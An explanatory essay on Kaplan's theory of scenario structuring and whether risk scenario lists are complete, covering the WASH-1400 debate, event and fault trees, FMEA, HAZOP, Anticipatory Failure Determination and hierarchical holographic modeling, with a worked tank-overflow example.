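# Scenario Structuring Theory and the Completeness of Risk Scenario Sets

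## What is a risk scenario, and why does it matter if the list is incomplete?

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating, in numbers, how often an activity will cause harm and how bad the harm will be. An analyst lists the ways things could go wrong, attaches a likelihood and a consequence to each, and adds up the results. Each entry on the list is a scenario, a described course of events that ends in a stated outcome, such as "a pipe breaks, the cooling fails and the reactor core melts". Engineers call their version probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and much of its early development came from attempts to work out how dangerous nuclear power stations are.

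The total includes only the scenarios on the list, so somebody has to find them first. The risk analyst Stan Kaplan called that part of the job the theory of scenario structuring (TSS). It builds on a definition of risk that Kaplan and a fellow consultant, B. John Garrick, published in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. They had already raised the concern about missing scenarios in that paper.

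### The set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (s_i, p_i, x_i), where s_i describes a scenario, p_i is its probability and x_i measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of such answers:

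R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N

They prefer this to the common formula "probability times consequence", which gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score whenever their products are equal.

Each s_i is a category of scenarios. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage, and no analyst could list them all separately. The categories should not overlap, because an event that falls under two of them would be counted twice.

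The analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up the likelihoods from the bottom of the list. The running total on each line is the likelihood of at least that much damage. The totals form a staircase when plotted against damage, and a smooth line through it is the risk curve. Here is an invented example for a chemical store, with likelihoods in occurrences per year.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Damage | At least this much damage, full list | At least this much damage, fire left out |
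|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.0100 | $1 million | 0.0125 | 0.0105 |
| Fire | 0.0020 | $10 million | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Explosion | 0.0005 | $100 million | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Leaving out the fire cuts the estimated frequency of a loss of $10 million or more to a fifth of its correct value. The estimate for losses of $100 million or more doesn't change, because the fire doesn't cause that much damage. Leaving out the explosion instead would end the curve at $10 million, which a reader would mistake for the worst case.

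Frequencies are never negative, so adding a missing scenario can raise the curve or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. An incomplete list therefore gives a lower bound, but only if the listed frequencies and damages are accurate and the categories do not overlap. An analyst who omits the fire but puts the leak at three times its true frequency will overstate the chance of a small loss and understate the chance of a large one.

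Kaplan and Garrick, however, regard risk as relative to the observer. They mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have said of course not, which was sensible given what he knew. His list of scenarios understated how often a hand in that mailbox would get bitten. But if risk depends on what the observer knows, it is a little odd to say that the list understated "the risk".

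Their vocabulary has room for this. Frequency, as Kaplan and Garrick use the word, is the result that repeated trials would give, even if the trials exist only as a thought experiment. Probability is a degree of confidence, fixed by the evidence a person has. The two combine in what they call the "probability of frequency" form, in which the analyst admits to not knowing how often scenario s_i occurs and replaces the single number with a probability curve over the possible frequencies, φ_i:

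R = {(s_i, p_i(φ_i), x_i)}

The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves. For any level of damage, the analyst is 90% confident that damage at least that severe occurs no more often than the 90% curve shows. But if the analyst builds the curves only from the scenarios on the list, the spread between them reflects only uncertainty about those scenarios, so adding uncertainty about the leak and the fire does not account for an explosion the analyst forgot to list.

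### The critic's objection and the Reactor Safety Study

Kaplan and Garrick use an imaginary critic to raise the problem of missing scenarios. The critic argues that every analysis is incomplete, because the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. The critic won't trust even a careful analysis, because the trouble lies with the scenarios nobody thought of.

They accept this as a point about risk analysis but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argue that any alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will have the same gap, so the gap cannot count against one option. This seems right only if the options are about equally well understood. We have probably seen more of the failure modes of a technology with a long operating record than of a new one, so the size of the gap should affect the choice. They also add an "other" category to the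 list and estimate its probability.

The critic's words paraphrase real criticism of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in final form in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the three-year, $3 million project, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Their team used event trees, which trace forward from a starting event to what might follow, and fault trees, which trace backward from a failure to its possible causes. They estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000 years of running a single reactor.

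A draft of WASH-1400 had gone out in August 1974, and about 90 organisations and individuals sent back some 1,800 pages of comments. NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) lists the Union of Concerned Scientists, the energy analyst Amory Lovins and several others as challenging the adequacy of fault trees. A main complaint was that fault trees cannot identify every cause of a system's failure and therefore make failure look less likely than it is, which is the chemical-store argument applied to reactors. The study team answered that it had never claimed to include every conceivable accident and had aimed to include enough of the significant contributions that adding more would hardly change the result.

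That did not settle the matter, and in July 1977 the NRC set up an outside review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) largely grant the critic's premise. A real plant has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first event to a final one, and even that count assumes that a valve is either open or closed, when sometimes it leaks. They conclude that completeness "in a mathematical sense" is impossible, and that analysts should instead be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out no significant contribution, by which the group meant a factor of two or more in overall risk.

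The group was "of mixed minds" about whether WASH-1400 passed that test. In its favour, nobody had found a new accident sequence since publication that would double or triple the estimated risk. The industry also had several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience, enough that warning signs of unlisted major accidents might have begun to appear. None had, with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and not by ten or more. Some had a nagging feeling that something would still turn up. Frank von Hippel dissented in a footnote. He doubted that the method, applied to anything as complex as a nuclear plant, could show with such confidence that core melts from known and unknown sequences together were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

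Von Hippel had a point about the experience, at least about the absence of core melts. Suppose the missing scenarios together caused one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the study's total. There would still be about a three-in-four chance of no melt in 300 reactor-years. The argument from warning signs is better, since partial failures happen more often than melts, but it relies on people recognising those signs.

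Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action contributed as little to risk as the study concluded. The study team had considered these scenarios and set them aside, so this criticism concerned the estimates of their contribution rather than the completeness of the list.

None of this shows that the study's total was too low. The review group counted incompleteness among the factors that pushed the estimate down, but it also found factors that pushed it up, such as cautious regulatory assumptions and the lack of credit for operators who improvise solutions. The group could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, only that its error bands were too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which compares the group's findings with earlier reviews by the Electric Power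 Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, goes further. It judges the study's numbers "most likely quite pessimistic" and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. An incomplete list gives a lower bound on the risk only if the rest of the calculation is sound, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it was.

### Three senses of "complete"

Part of the trouble was that the critics and the study team meant different things by a complete list.

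A list is logically complete if every possible course of events falls under some entry. An analyst can ensure this by definition, by adding the "other" category, and physics can sometimes provide it too. The NRC made such a physical argument for the reactor core. Nearly all the radioactivity stays in the fuel unless the fuel melts, and the fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes. That can happen only through a loss of coolant or through a transient, a disturbance in which the core's power exceeds the cooling. If the physics is right, every core melt belongs under one of those headings. But the headings don't identify which pump, cable or operator's mistake will be responsible, and the arguments over WASH-1400 were mostly about that level of detail.

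A much stronger demand is that the analysts have identified every scenario individually. The imaginary critic's complaint depends on this demand. The review group thought it was impossible to meet, and the study team never claimed to have met it, so the complaint is a weak objection to WASH-1400 in particular.

In the remaining sense, a list is complete if the analysts have identified all the important scenarios. This is the useful sense, but also the hardest to check. Importance depends on a threshold, and omissions that each fall below it can still add up. The WASH-1400 team had not estimated the risk from large electrical fires in the draft. After the Browns Ferry fire, they estimated that such a fire would lead to a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years at that plant. That would raise the study's total by a fifth, well short of the review group's factor of two, but five omissions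 of that size would double the risk. Analysts can make rough estimates for the sequences they knowingly leave out and add them up, but they can't do this for sequences nobody has identified. The WASH-1400 team said they had added up the known omissions and that the sum was small. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt this, but had not checked it themselves.

A scenario can also be on the list but left out of the total. The study team named sabotage as a possible cause of a core melt, but said that no method existed for estimating its probability comprehensively. They argued that its consequences could be no worse than those of the largest accidents they had studied. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagreed, arguing that an attacker could defeat many of the things that normally limit a release. Under the 1981 definition, sabotage was a scenario (s) with a disputed upper limit on its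 consequences (x) and no estimated probability (p).

Kaplan's own wording moved around on this. The first version of the definition in the 1981 paper asks only for all the scenarios "we can think of". Sixteen years later, Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the text of a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, defines risk as the complete set of triplets and writes a small "c" after the bracket to mark it:

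R = {(S_i, L_i, X_i)}_c

L, for likelihood, can be a frequency, a probability or a probability of frequency. Kaplan explains that the "c" is there because the analyst wants to know all the possible scenarios, or "at least all the important ones". These are quite different requirements. Analysts can tell whether they have written down everything they can think of, but they can infer little from that about what they have missed. They cannot tell from the list whether it includes everything important, because that depends on how the plant or project actually behaves. Kaplan calls finding scenarios "part science and a large part art", and he tells analysts to begin by writing a very clear description of the success scenario, in which everything goes as planned.

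## How are risk scenarios derived from a success scenario?

Suppose an operator uses a pump to fill a tank every afternoon. In the success scenario, which Kaplan calls S0, the operator starts the pump, the level rises, and a level sensor stops the pump at the full mark. A separate alarm higher up the tank stays silent in S0, but sounds if the level passes the full mark so that the operator can stop the pump by hand.

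Kaplan suggests thinking of S0 as a trajectory in the system's state space, the set of all conditions the system could be in. A condition of the tank might consist of the liquid level, whether the pump is running and whether the sensor works. Each combination is one point, and a normal fill traces a path from "empty, pump running" to "full, pump stopped".

Every risk scenario is, almost by definition, a departure from the success scenario. If two fills of the tank start in the same condition and only one ends badly, they must diverge at some point. The event at which they diverge is the initiating event, and the risk scenario continues from there to an end state, such as "tank overflows". Looking only for departures therefore excludes no risk scenarios, and it lets an analyst replace the vague question "what could go wrong?" with narrower questions about each stage of the fill.

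The point where a risk scenario departs from S0 depends on how the analyst defines S0. If S0 covers a single fill, the initiating event could be a corroded sensor failing to stop the pump. If S0 covers a year of operation, the initiating event may be an earlier skipped inspection. The analyst also chooses the end state, which could be the tank overflowing or the liquid reaching a stream, but the scenario must extend far enough to estimate the damage.

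S0 can also describe something other than an industrial process. Kaplan applies the same scheme to toxicity experiments, where the laboratory animal stays healthy in S0 and gets sick in S1.

### Trees in both directions

One way to find risk scenarios is to identify the initiating events and work forward. An initiating event usually leads to many scenarios, depending on what happens next. Together they form what Kaplan calls an outgoing tree, which is the same as an event tree in WASH-1400. For example, the tank's sensor might fail in 1 fill in 100, and the operator might miss the alarm 1 time in 10.

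| Scenario | What happens | Fills per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | The sensor stops the pump | 990 |
| S1 | The sensor fails, and the operator hears the alarm and stops the pump | 9 |
| S2 | The sensor fails, the operator misses the alarm and the tank overflows | 1 |

The last line comes from multiplying along the branch:

P(overflow) = P(sensor fails) × P(operator misses alarm, given that the sensor has failed) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

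The condition in the second factor is important. If the alarm took its reading from the same sensor, the tree would look the same, but the alarm would stay silent in the fills where the operator needed it, and the tank would overflow in 1 fill in 100.

Kaplan includes S0 in the set of triplets, so the likelihoods in the table add up to 1. They would do so even if some scenarios were missing, because the sensor either works or fails in every fill. Any trouble unrelated to the sensor is counted among the 990 good fills.

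The analyst can also work backward from the end states that matter, which gives an incoming tree, or fault tree. For the tank to overflow, the pump has to keep running past the full mark and the operator has to fail to stop it. The pump will keep running if the sensor fails, or if the sensor sends its signal but the pump's switch sticks. An analyst who started from the sensor would have missed the stuck switch.

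Working backward has the opposite weakness, because it misses sequences that lead to end states the analyst hasn't listed. The sensor might fail by reporting a full tank when the tank is empty, so the pump never starts and whatever the tank supplies runs dry. An analyst working forward from "sensor fails" will probably notice this, but one working backward from "tank overflows" has no reason to. *Tree Analysis*, a guide for practitioners, warns that a fault tree includes only the faults that contribute to its top event (the failure at the head of the tree), and of those only the ones the team considers most credible.

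Kaplan also mentions starting from a middle state, such as "level above the full mark, pump still running". The analyst draws an incoming tree to show how the system could get there and an outgoing tree to show what could follow. This saves a lot of work because, if there are ten ways into the state and ten ways out, twenty branches describe a hundred scenarios.

The saving holds only if what happens after the middle state doesn't depend on how the system reached it. Suppose again that the alarm shares the sensor. If the pump's switch sticks, the alarm still works and the operator has a nine-in-ten chance of stopping the overflow, but if the sensor fails, the alarm doesn't sound. The analyst then has to split the middle state into "too full, alarm working" and "too full, alarm not working", and give each its own outgoing tree.

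### Walking along the success scenario

Many engineers look for failures with methods older than Kaplan's theory, and Kaplan's talk doesn't discuss the two best known. *New Tools for Failure and Risk Analysis*, a book Kaplan published in 1999 with Svetlana Visnepolschi, Boris Zlotin and Alla Zusman, connects the older methods to his theory. According to Domb's *Book Review* (2000), its first chapter surveys the standard methods and explains how each uses the scenario tree.

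Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) began with the US armed forces in 1949. The analyst lists the ways, or "modes", in which a system can fail and records what the system does as a result. *A Tutorial on Varieties of Possibility Analysis* (Ladkin, 2025) describes how FMEA spread through safety-related industries after Ford adopted it in the later 1970s, following the controversy over fires in the Ford Pinto. It is now so standard that the US Coast Guard, investigating the 2023 implosion of the *Titan* submersible, said that FMEA or a similar method would have been essential for such an untested design.

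In Kaplan's terms, each failure mode is an initiating event and its effect is a very short outgoing tree. For the tank, the analyst would ask how the sensor, pump, switch and alarm could each fail to do what S0 requires. But if the analyst considers only one failure at a time, the overflow may not appear. If the sensor fails, the alarm sounds and the operator stops the pump, and if the operator isn't listening, the sensor still stops the pump. The liquid spills only when both fail, and the analyst needs a tree to see that combination.

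A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines the process more than the parts. A team takes each section or step of the plant, states what should be happening there, and applies a set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "No flow" during the fill means the tank stays empty, and "more level" means it overfills. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, so a deviation can act as a middle state with a small tree on either side.

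In both methods, analysts therefore go through S0 and ask at each point what could deviate. Ungvari, in *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet*, objects that this ties the search to the designers' intentions. The analysts start from the system's intended function and consider its absence, often in the same frame of mind in which they designed the system. Ungvari gives the example of a handgun, whose function is to shoot a bullet. An analysis of how it might fail to shoot would not include a child shooting other children at school, because the gun works in that scenario.

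This criticism is fair when an analysis covers only the gun's mechanism. It is less damaging to Kaplan's procedure, because an analyst can write an S0 in which the gun stays locked away and nobody gets shot, which makes the school shooting a clear departure. But the analyst has to think of including the lock in S0, and by then has almost thought of the shooting scenario already.

### Asking how to make the system fail

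In his talk, Kaplan recommends a different way of prompting the analyst, called Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD). The analyst asks how to make something go wrong on purpose, instead of asking what could go wrong. AFD is the part of TRIZ (the Russian acronym for Genrich Altshuller's theory of inventive problem solving) that deals with failures. Kaplan likes this approach because it turns the search for scenarios into an inventive problem, so the analyst can use all of TRIZ's techniques.

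Chybowski, Gawdzińska and Souchkov (2018), in *Applying the Anticipatory Failure Determination at a Very Early Stage*, trace the method to "subversion analysis", also called sabotage analysis, which Zlotin originated in 1977 and developed with Zusman in the 1980s. The method got its present name in the United States. Kaplan combined it with scenario structuring in a June 1997 conference paper, "Finding Failures before They Find Us", and then in the 1999 book.

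The book has two versions of the method. AFD-1 is for a failure that has already happened and that nobody can explain. The analyst tries to work out how to produce it every time, and then runs experiments to check the answer. AFD-2 is for failures that haven't happened yet, and it begins much as Kaplan's own procedure does:

1. State the problem and identify the success scenario.
2. Invert the problem, so that the aim is to produce the failure.
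3. Write down the obvious ways of doing it.
4. List the resources available in and around the system, including materials, energy, space, time, information and people.
5. Use checklists and TRIZ techniques to invent less obvious ways.
6. Look for ways to make the damage worse and to hide it.
7. Analyse the results and prevent the failures.

The list of resources is probably the most useful addition. A saboteur is limited to the resources present, so the analyst examines all of them, whether or not they have a function in S0.

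For the tank, the inverted problem is how to make it overflow. The obvious way is to break the sensor and distract the operator, which the tree already includes. A saboteur looking for another way could use the source of the liquid. Suppose it is a reservoir uphill from the tank. Liquid will then run down the pipe without the pump unless it is held back by the supply valve, which closes when the pump stops. If the valve leaks, the tank will keep filling slowly all night, and although the sensor will work and the alarm will sound, nobody will be in the building to hear it.

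This scenario was missing from the tree because the S0 at the start of this section ends when the pump stops. The leak happens afterwards, so it had no path to depart from. To include it, the analyst has to extend S0 to include the level staying at the full mark until morning. If the valve leaked badly enough to cause an overflow after 1 fill in 500, with nobody there to hear the alarm, overflows would rise from about 1 in 1,000 fills to about 3 in 1,000.

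The other methods could also have found the leaking valve. A fault-tree analyst could have found it by asking how liquid can enter a full tank, instead of why the pump didn't stop. A HAZOP team could have found it by applying "more flow" to the hours when there should be no flow. A backward search can probably find any scenario that the inverted question can, since both start from a bad outcome and look for a way to get there. The case for AFD therefore has to be that people think of more scenarios when they imagine themselves as saboteurs, a psychological claim that should be possible to test. *Hazard/threat identification* (Jensen and Aven, 2017) similarly argues that finding harmful events is fundamentally a creative act, so the analyst should invent them rather than search for them.

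### Does the inverted question find more scenarios?

*New Risk Assessment for Innovation Management* (Zeihsel, Thurnes and Visnepolschi, 2012) describes a North American chemical plant where a small amount of harmless but foul-smelling gas had leaked through a scrubber and upset people at a nearby school. The company called in AFD specialists, who set themselves the much more ambitious goal of finding a way to blow up a gasholder containing over 100 tons of pressurised liquid gas. The plant's staff regarded this as a fantasy.

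But the plant had two gasholders containing gases that reacted explosively when mixed, which normally happened only inside the reactor. The specialists looked for a way to bring the gases together somewhere else. They found that both gasholders connected to the scrubber through the same ventilation line, which had one manual valve and one computer-controlled valve. If either valve closed, the gases could mix in whichever gasholder had the lower pressure. A human mistake or a computer glitch could have closed a valve at any time in the plant's ten years of operation.

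The valves had no purpose in normal operation. Engineers had needed them to test the scrubber during installation, and removing them afterwards was expensive. Regular checks with HAZOP and similar techniques may have missed the valves because a team that follows the process from one function to the next has little reason to stop at a part without a function. To keep the valves open, the company welded a rod to the wheel of the manual one and disconnected the wires of the other.

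It is a good story, and the hazard sounds real. But the specialists differed from the plant's staff in more than the question they asked. They were outsiders, had time set aside for the job, and had decided in advance to look for the worst accident they could imagine. No second group of outsiders did a fresh HAZOP for comparison. Visnepolschi also co-wrote the 1999 book and worked for Ideation International, which published it and sells AFD software, and people selling a method tend to write up its successes.

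Ungvari's fact sheet rates the thoroughness of FMEA as "fair to good" and that of AFD as "good to excellent", but gives no data for either rating.

Case studies that use AFD alone can't show whether it finds more scenarios than other methods. Chybowski and colleagues applied a version of it to a proposed system that would reduce a ship's drag by heating the water around the hull to make bubbles. They listed 18 potential failures, but we can't tell whether 18 is a lot without another team's list. The 18 entries also may not be 18 separate scenarios. "Loss of system supervision by the operator" is an initiating event, an overheated heater is more like a middle state, and a death in the water is an end state. "Heaters are off" and "system is temporarily out of service" overlap. The entries would have to be joined into complete scenarios, and the double counting removed, before the total could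 be compared with another method's.

Soares (2014), in *Determinação antecipada de falhas*, gets closer to a comparison. Soares had one development engineer use AFD to analyse two faults that had appeared in household appliances after launch, even though the manufacturer had put both products through FMEA. The engineer already knew what had gone wrong, so the study could show at most that AFD can explain a known failure.

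In one case Soares describes, an air conditioner's outdoor unit kept shutting itself down. The engineer's ideas for causing the fault involved blocking the pipes, the filter and the capillary, a narrow tube that maintains a pressure difference. But the manufacturer's FMEA sheet already listed blockages in the outlet pipe, the filter and the capillary. FMEA teams commonly score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection and multiply the three. The obstructed or twisted capillary scored 7 × 6 × 5 = 210, the highest of the entries that Soares reproduces, yet the space for actions next to it held only a dash. If one of these blockages caused the shutdowns, the company needed to act on a scenario it had already found rather than look for a better way of finding scenarios. Soares concludes that AFD can usefully complement FMEA, which seems reasonable but doesn't follow from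 this case.

A 2019 book chapter by Silva and Carvalho seems to be the closest thing to a proper test of AFD. They noted that people made many claims for AFD but that few real cases were available, and they could find no earlier systematic comparison with FMEA. So they compared the two methods in theory, then had engineering students learn both, apply them and evaluate the results. They concluded that AFD is sound and could serve as an alternative or an addition to FMEA, which is a much weaker claim than that it finds more scenarios. It is also hard to know how far the students' experience applies to engineers who have run a plant for ten years and are confident they know how it fails.

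A more convincing trial would have similar teams analyse the same system, some with the inverted question and some without, and have a third party check their lists against later failures. No such trial appears to exist. Adding the inverted question to an analysis seems easy and sensible, but there is little evidence so far about how much it helps.

Sunday (2014), in *Extension and modification of anticipatory failure determination approach based on I-TRIZ*, argues that both versions of AFD in the 1999 book have weaknesses and proposes a third, AFD-3. Chybowski and colleagues describe AFD-3 as a response to the original versions' limits in predicting failures caused by human error, poor organisation or bad ergonomic design. AFD is built around an imaginary saboteur, whose deliberate attacks may not be much of a guide to what a tired operator does by accident.

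AFD also does not supply likelihood, the second member of the risk triplet. Zeihsel and colleagues admit that it is very hard to estimate the likelihood of invented failures, and they suggest asking instead whether the resources the failure needs are available. The tank has a reservoir uphill, a pipe and a long night, so the valve scenario is possible. But this doesn't help the analyst decide whether it occurs in 1 fill in 500 or 1 in 50,000, a difference that determines whether the scenario dominates the risk of overflow or hardly affects it.

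### What a description of success can leave out

Ladkin separates two tasks that analysts tend to conflate: choosing the terms in which to describe the possibilities, and showing that the list contains every possibility those terms can express. Neither FMEA nor hazard analysis has a generally agreed way of doing this, and one textbook simply tells the team to brainstorm. The international standard for FMEA covers neither task, and Ladkin recalls trying unsuccessfully to get its committee to add something on how to make sure all the failure modes are considered.

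The analyst can sometimes check the list rigorously. Suppose the analyst ignores the exact level in the tank's state space and records only whether the pump is running, whether the sensor works and whether the operator has heard the alarm. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, few enough to check one by one. But none of them includes the leaking valve, so even a careful check of all eight won't reveal it. Adding "valve sealed or leaking" makes 16 combinations, which the analyst can also check, but the analyst has to think of the valve first.

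Ladkin's example is a single-track railway. Engineers described it in terms of trains and blocks (sections of line), which led to software for a dispatching protocol that guarantees no two trains are ever in the same block. The description has no terms for a fallen tree or a helicopter that drops its load on the line. Ladkin is fairly unconcerned by this, because rail engineers don't plan helicopter flights and a limited vocabulary is often a sensible limit on their task. That seems right for designing a signalling protocol. It seems less suitable for a risk assessment, which aims to estimate how often passengers get hurt, because a passenger hurt by a falling tree should count.

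Describing a system as a set of parts that can each work or fail raises a related problem. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a newer method of hazard analysis, points out that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components when none of them has failed. For example, if the sensor stops the pump at the full mark and a cleaner then empties a hose into the tank, the tank overflows even though everything has worked as designed. An analyst who asks how each part could fail will miss this, but one who has written "nothing else enters the tank" into S0 might catch it.

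The completeness of the scenario list depends heavily on the description of S0, and Kaplan gives no test for whether that description is itself complete. Once the system is described, the analyst can use the procedure to decide where to look for scenarios, but choosing what to describe is a large part of what Kaplan calls the art of finding scenarios. Describing the system again from a different perspective can reveal what the first description left out. Haimes's hierarchical holographic modeling does this systematically, and *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) treats it as one more method within the theory.

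## How does hierarchical holographic modeling find scenarios?

Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer and founding director of a risk-management centre at the University of Virginia, introduced hierarchical holographic modeling (HHM) in 1981. He reasoned that a large system has too many aspects for one model to cover. In *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, Haimes (2004) quotes the original paper: to document a system's components and objectives together with its geographical, economic, political, legal and other aspects "is quite impossible with a single model analysis and interpretation". The analyst therefore describes the system from several perspectives and breaks each description down into its own hierarchy.

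For example, Haimes, Lambert and colleagues (2002), in *A Risk Assessment Methodology for Critical Transportation Infrastructure*, a report for Virginia's transport department, mention four ways to divide a transport system: by mode (land, rail, water and air), by region, by time (short, medium and long term) and by function (operations, maintenance and research). The department divides highway maintenance by region. That works for local problems such as potholes, but an analyst who used only the regional division would have trouble placing a software fault that affects every region at once.

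Haimes calls the top-level headings of the diagram head-topics and the entries beneath them subtopics. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Schauppner (2006) explains that "hierarchical" refers to risks at different levels, from a single component up to a system made of other systems, and "holographic" to looking at them from several perspectives.

The diagrams can get very large. Lamm's (2001) master's thesis, *Assessing and Managing Risks to Information Assurance*, which Haimes supervised, applies HHM to the US Army's information systems and produces 92 head-topics and over 1,300 subtopics. The perspectives overlap on purpose, which Lamm encourages. Someone who misses a problem when thinking about hardware gets another chance to notice it when thinking about staff.

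### From boxes to scenarios

A diagram of this kind is not yet a list of scenarios. Haimes's diagram for a small city's water utility has a box for "modems", for instance, which doesn't describe anything going wrong. Kaplan's conference paper *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001) supplies the missing step:

1. Treat the whole diagram as a picture of the success scenario, S0.
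2. Read each box as a set of actions or results that must occur for the system to succeed.
3. Read the same box again as the set of risk scenarios in which at least one of those actions or results fails to occur.
4. Combine the sets from all the boxes. Kaplan calls their union "a complete set of risk scenarios".

Schauppner applies this to rebuilding a country after a war. If the aim includes a representative government, "elections" becomes a box, and success requires a free electoral process that can sustain itself. The same box covers every scenario in which the elections fail.

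Here is a small version for the tank from the previous section, with three perspectives and two boxes in each.

| Perspective | What must happen for success | What the box covers as a set of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The sensor stops the pump at the full mark | The sensor breaks, or the pump's switch sticks |
| Components | The supply valve seals when the pump stops | Liquid keeps running in through a leaking valve |
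| Organisation | Purchasing staff warn the operator before changing the liquid | A different liquid arrives and nobody adjusts the instruments |
| Organisation | An operator is on duty throughout the fill | The alarm sounds in an empty room |
| Time | The level stays at the full mark until morning | The tank overflows during the night |
| Time | The parts keep working between inspections | The sensor corrodes before anyone checks it |

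The purchasing box leads to a scenario that the component boxes don't bring to mind. Suppose the tank is 4.5 metres tall, the full mark is at 4.0 metres and the alarm is set at 4.2. The sensor and the alarm both calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank. The purchasing department buys a cheaper liquid that is 15% less dense, so it exerts less pressure at the same depth. When the liquid reaches the rim, both instruments read about 3.8 metres, so the pump keeps running, the alarm stays silent and the tank overflows.

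An analyst going through the components could still have written down "sensor reads low", but would naturally have looked next for a fault in the sensor. Both instruments measure the pressure correctly. The mistake is that one department didn't talk to another, which is much easier to notice when the model has a box for communication between departments.

The leaking supply valve, however, appears twice, under components because the valve doesn't seal and under time because the level changes overnight. This makes the analyst less likely to miss the leak but more likely to count it twice. Double counting would raise the estimate for all overflows from about 3 per 1,000 fills to about 5.

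### Is the union complete?

Kaplan's claim follows from elementary logic, provided we are careful about what it covers. Let A_i be the set of all courses of events that meet requirement i. S0 is now the set of courses that meet every requirement on the diagram, rather than a single path:

S0 = A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ ... ∩ A_n

Any course of events outside S0 must fail at least one requirement. Everything outside S0 is therefore

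A_1ᶜ ∪ A_2ᶜ ∪ ... ∪ A_nᶜ

where A_iᶜ is the set of courses that fail requirement i. This is the union of Kaplan's boxes, and it contains every possible departure from success as the analyst has described it. It also contains the combinations, because a scenario in which the sensor breaks while nobody is on duty lies inside both boxes.

But a course of events can meet every requirement on the diagram and still end badly. Suppose fuel seeps into the reservoir that supplies the tank. The sensor stops the pump, the valve seals, the purchasing staff have changed nothing, an operator is on duty, the level holds until morning and all the parts work. The tank is now full of contaminated liquid, but none of the six boxes covers the quality of the liquid. The analyst can add a seventh box for purity, but the diagram doesn't show whether any other requirements are missing.

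So the union is complete only if the boxes include every requirement of success. In Kaplan's reading, the analyst therefore has to describe success fully instead of trying to list every failure.

This could be a real gain because one requirement, such as "nothing else enters the tank", can cover many failures that nobody has pictured. People who run a plant also probably know more about how it works than about all the ways it might break. But they are likely to leave out conditions that have always held. An operator who has pumped the same liquid for twenty years has no reason to write down its density as a requirement.

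A complete union is also easy to get. A diagram with the single box "the fill goes well" is logically complete, like a list with an "other" category, but nobody could use it to find a leaking valve.

Published HHM diagrams also fit Kaplan's reading less well than the tank does. The Virginia diagram's eight head-topics include deliberate attacks and natural hazards, and Lamm's subtopics include "terrorists" and "hacker groups and individuals". These are threats rather than requirements. An analyst can turn them into requirements by writing "no terrorist gets into the network", but then the description of success is just a list of known dangers with "no" in front of each, and it is exactly as complete as that list.

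Requirements can also conflict. Schauppner points out that using force against an insurgency may improve security in the short term while deepening distrust between religious groups, which makes a lasting representative government harder to achieve. If no course of events can meet both requirements as the analyst has written them, S0 is empty. Every possible future then counts as a risk scenario, so the set is complete but doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad. To avoid this, the analyst has to say how much security and how much trust would be enough.

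Most people who apply HHM claim less than Kaplan does. Haimes writes that an HHM captures "nearly all" possible risk scenarios, but doesn't explain how to measure "nearly". The Virginia report says that the HHM "is never finished". Lamm disclaims completeness outright and expects that a 93rd head-topic may eventually turn up, which seems the most defensible position. Lamm also writes that the perspectives an HHM can represent are limited only by the analyst's knowledge, creativity and imagination, and by the suitability of the modelling. Lamm counts this as an advantage, but the same limits make any list of scenarios incomplete.

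### Cutting the list down

A diagram with hundreds of boxes produces more scenarios than anyone can study in detail. Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert (2002), in *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling*, set out an eight-phase method for dealing with them. With some details from the Virginia report, the phases are:

1. **Scenario identification.** The analyst builds an HHM of the success scenario and derives risk scenarios from it.
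2. **Scenario filtering.** The analyst sets aside scenarios outside the responsibilities or interests of the person who will use the results.
3. **Bi-criteria filtering and ranking.** Experts place each remaining scenario in a table, with likelihood in words ("seldom", "likely") along one side and consequences along the other. The analyst usually keeps the ones in the two most severe classes.
4. **Multi-criteria evaluation.** The analyst rates each scenario on eleven criteria, such as whether anyone could detect it in time and whether its effects would spread to other systems.
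5. **Quantitative ranking.** The analyst repeats the table with numerical probabilities in place of words.
6. **Risk management.** The team compares possible remedies by cost, performance and how much they reduce the risk.
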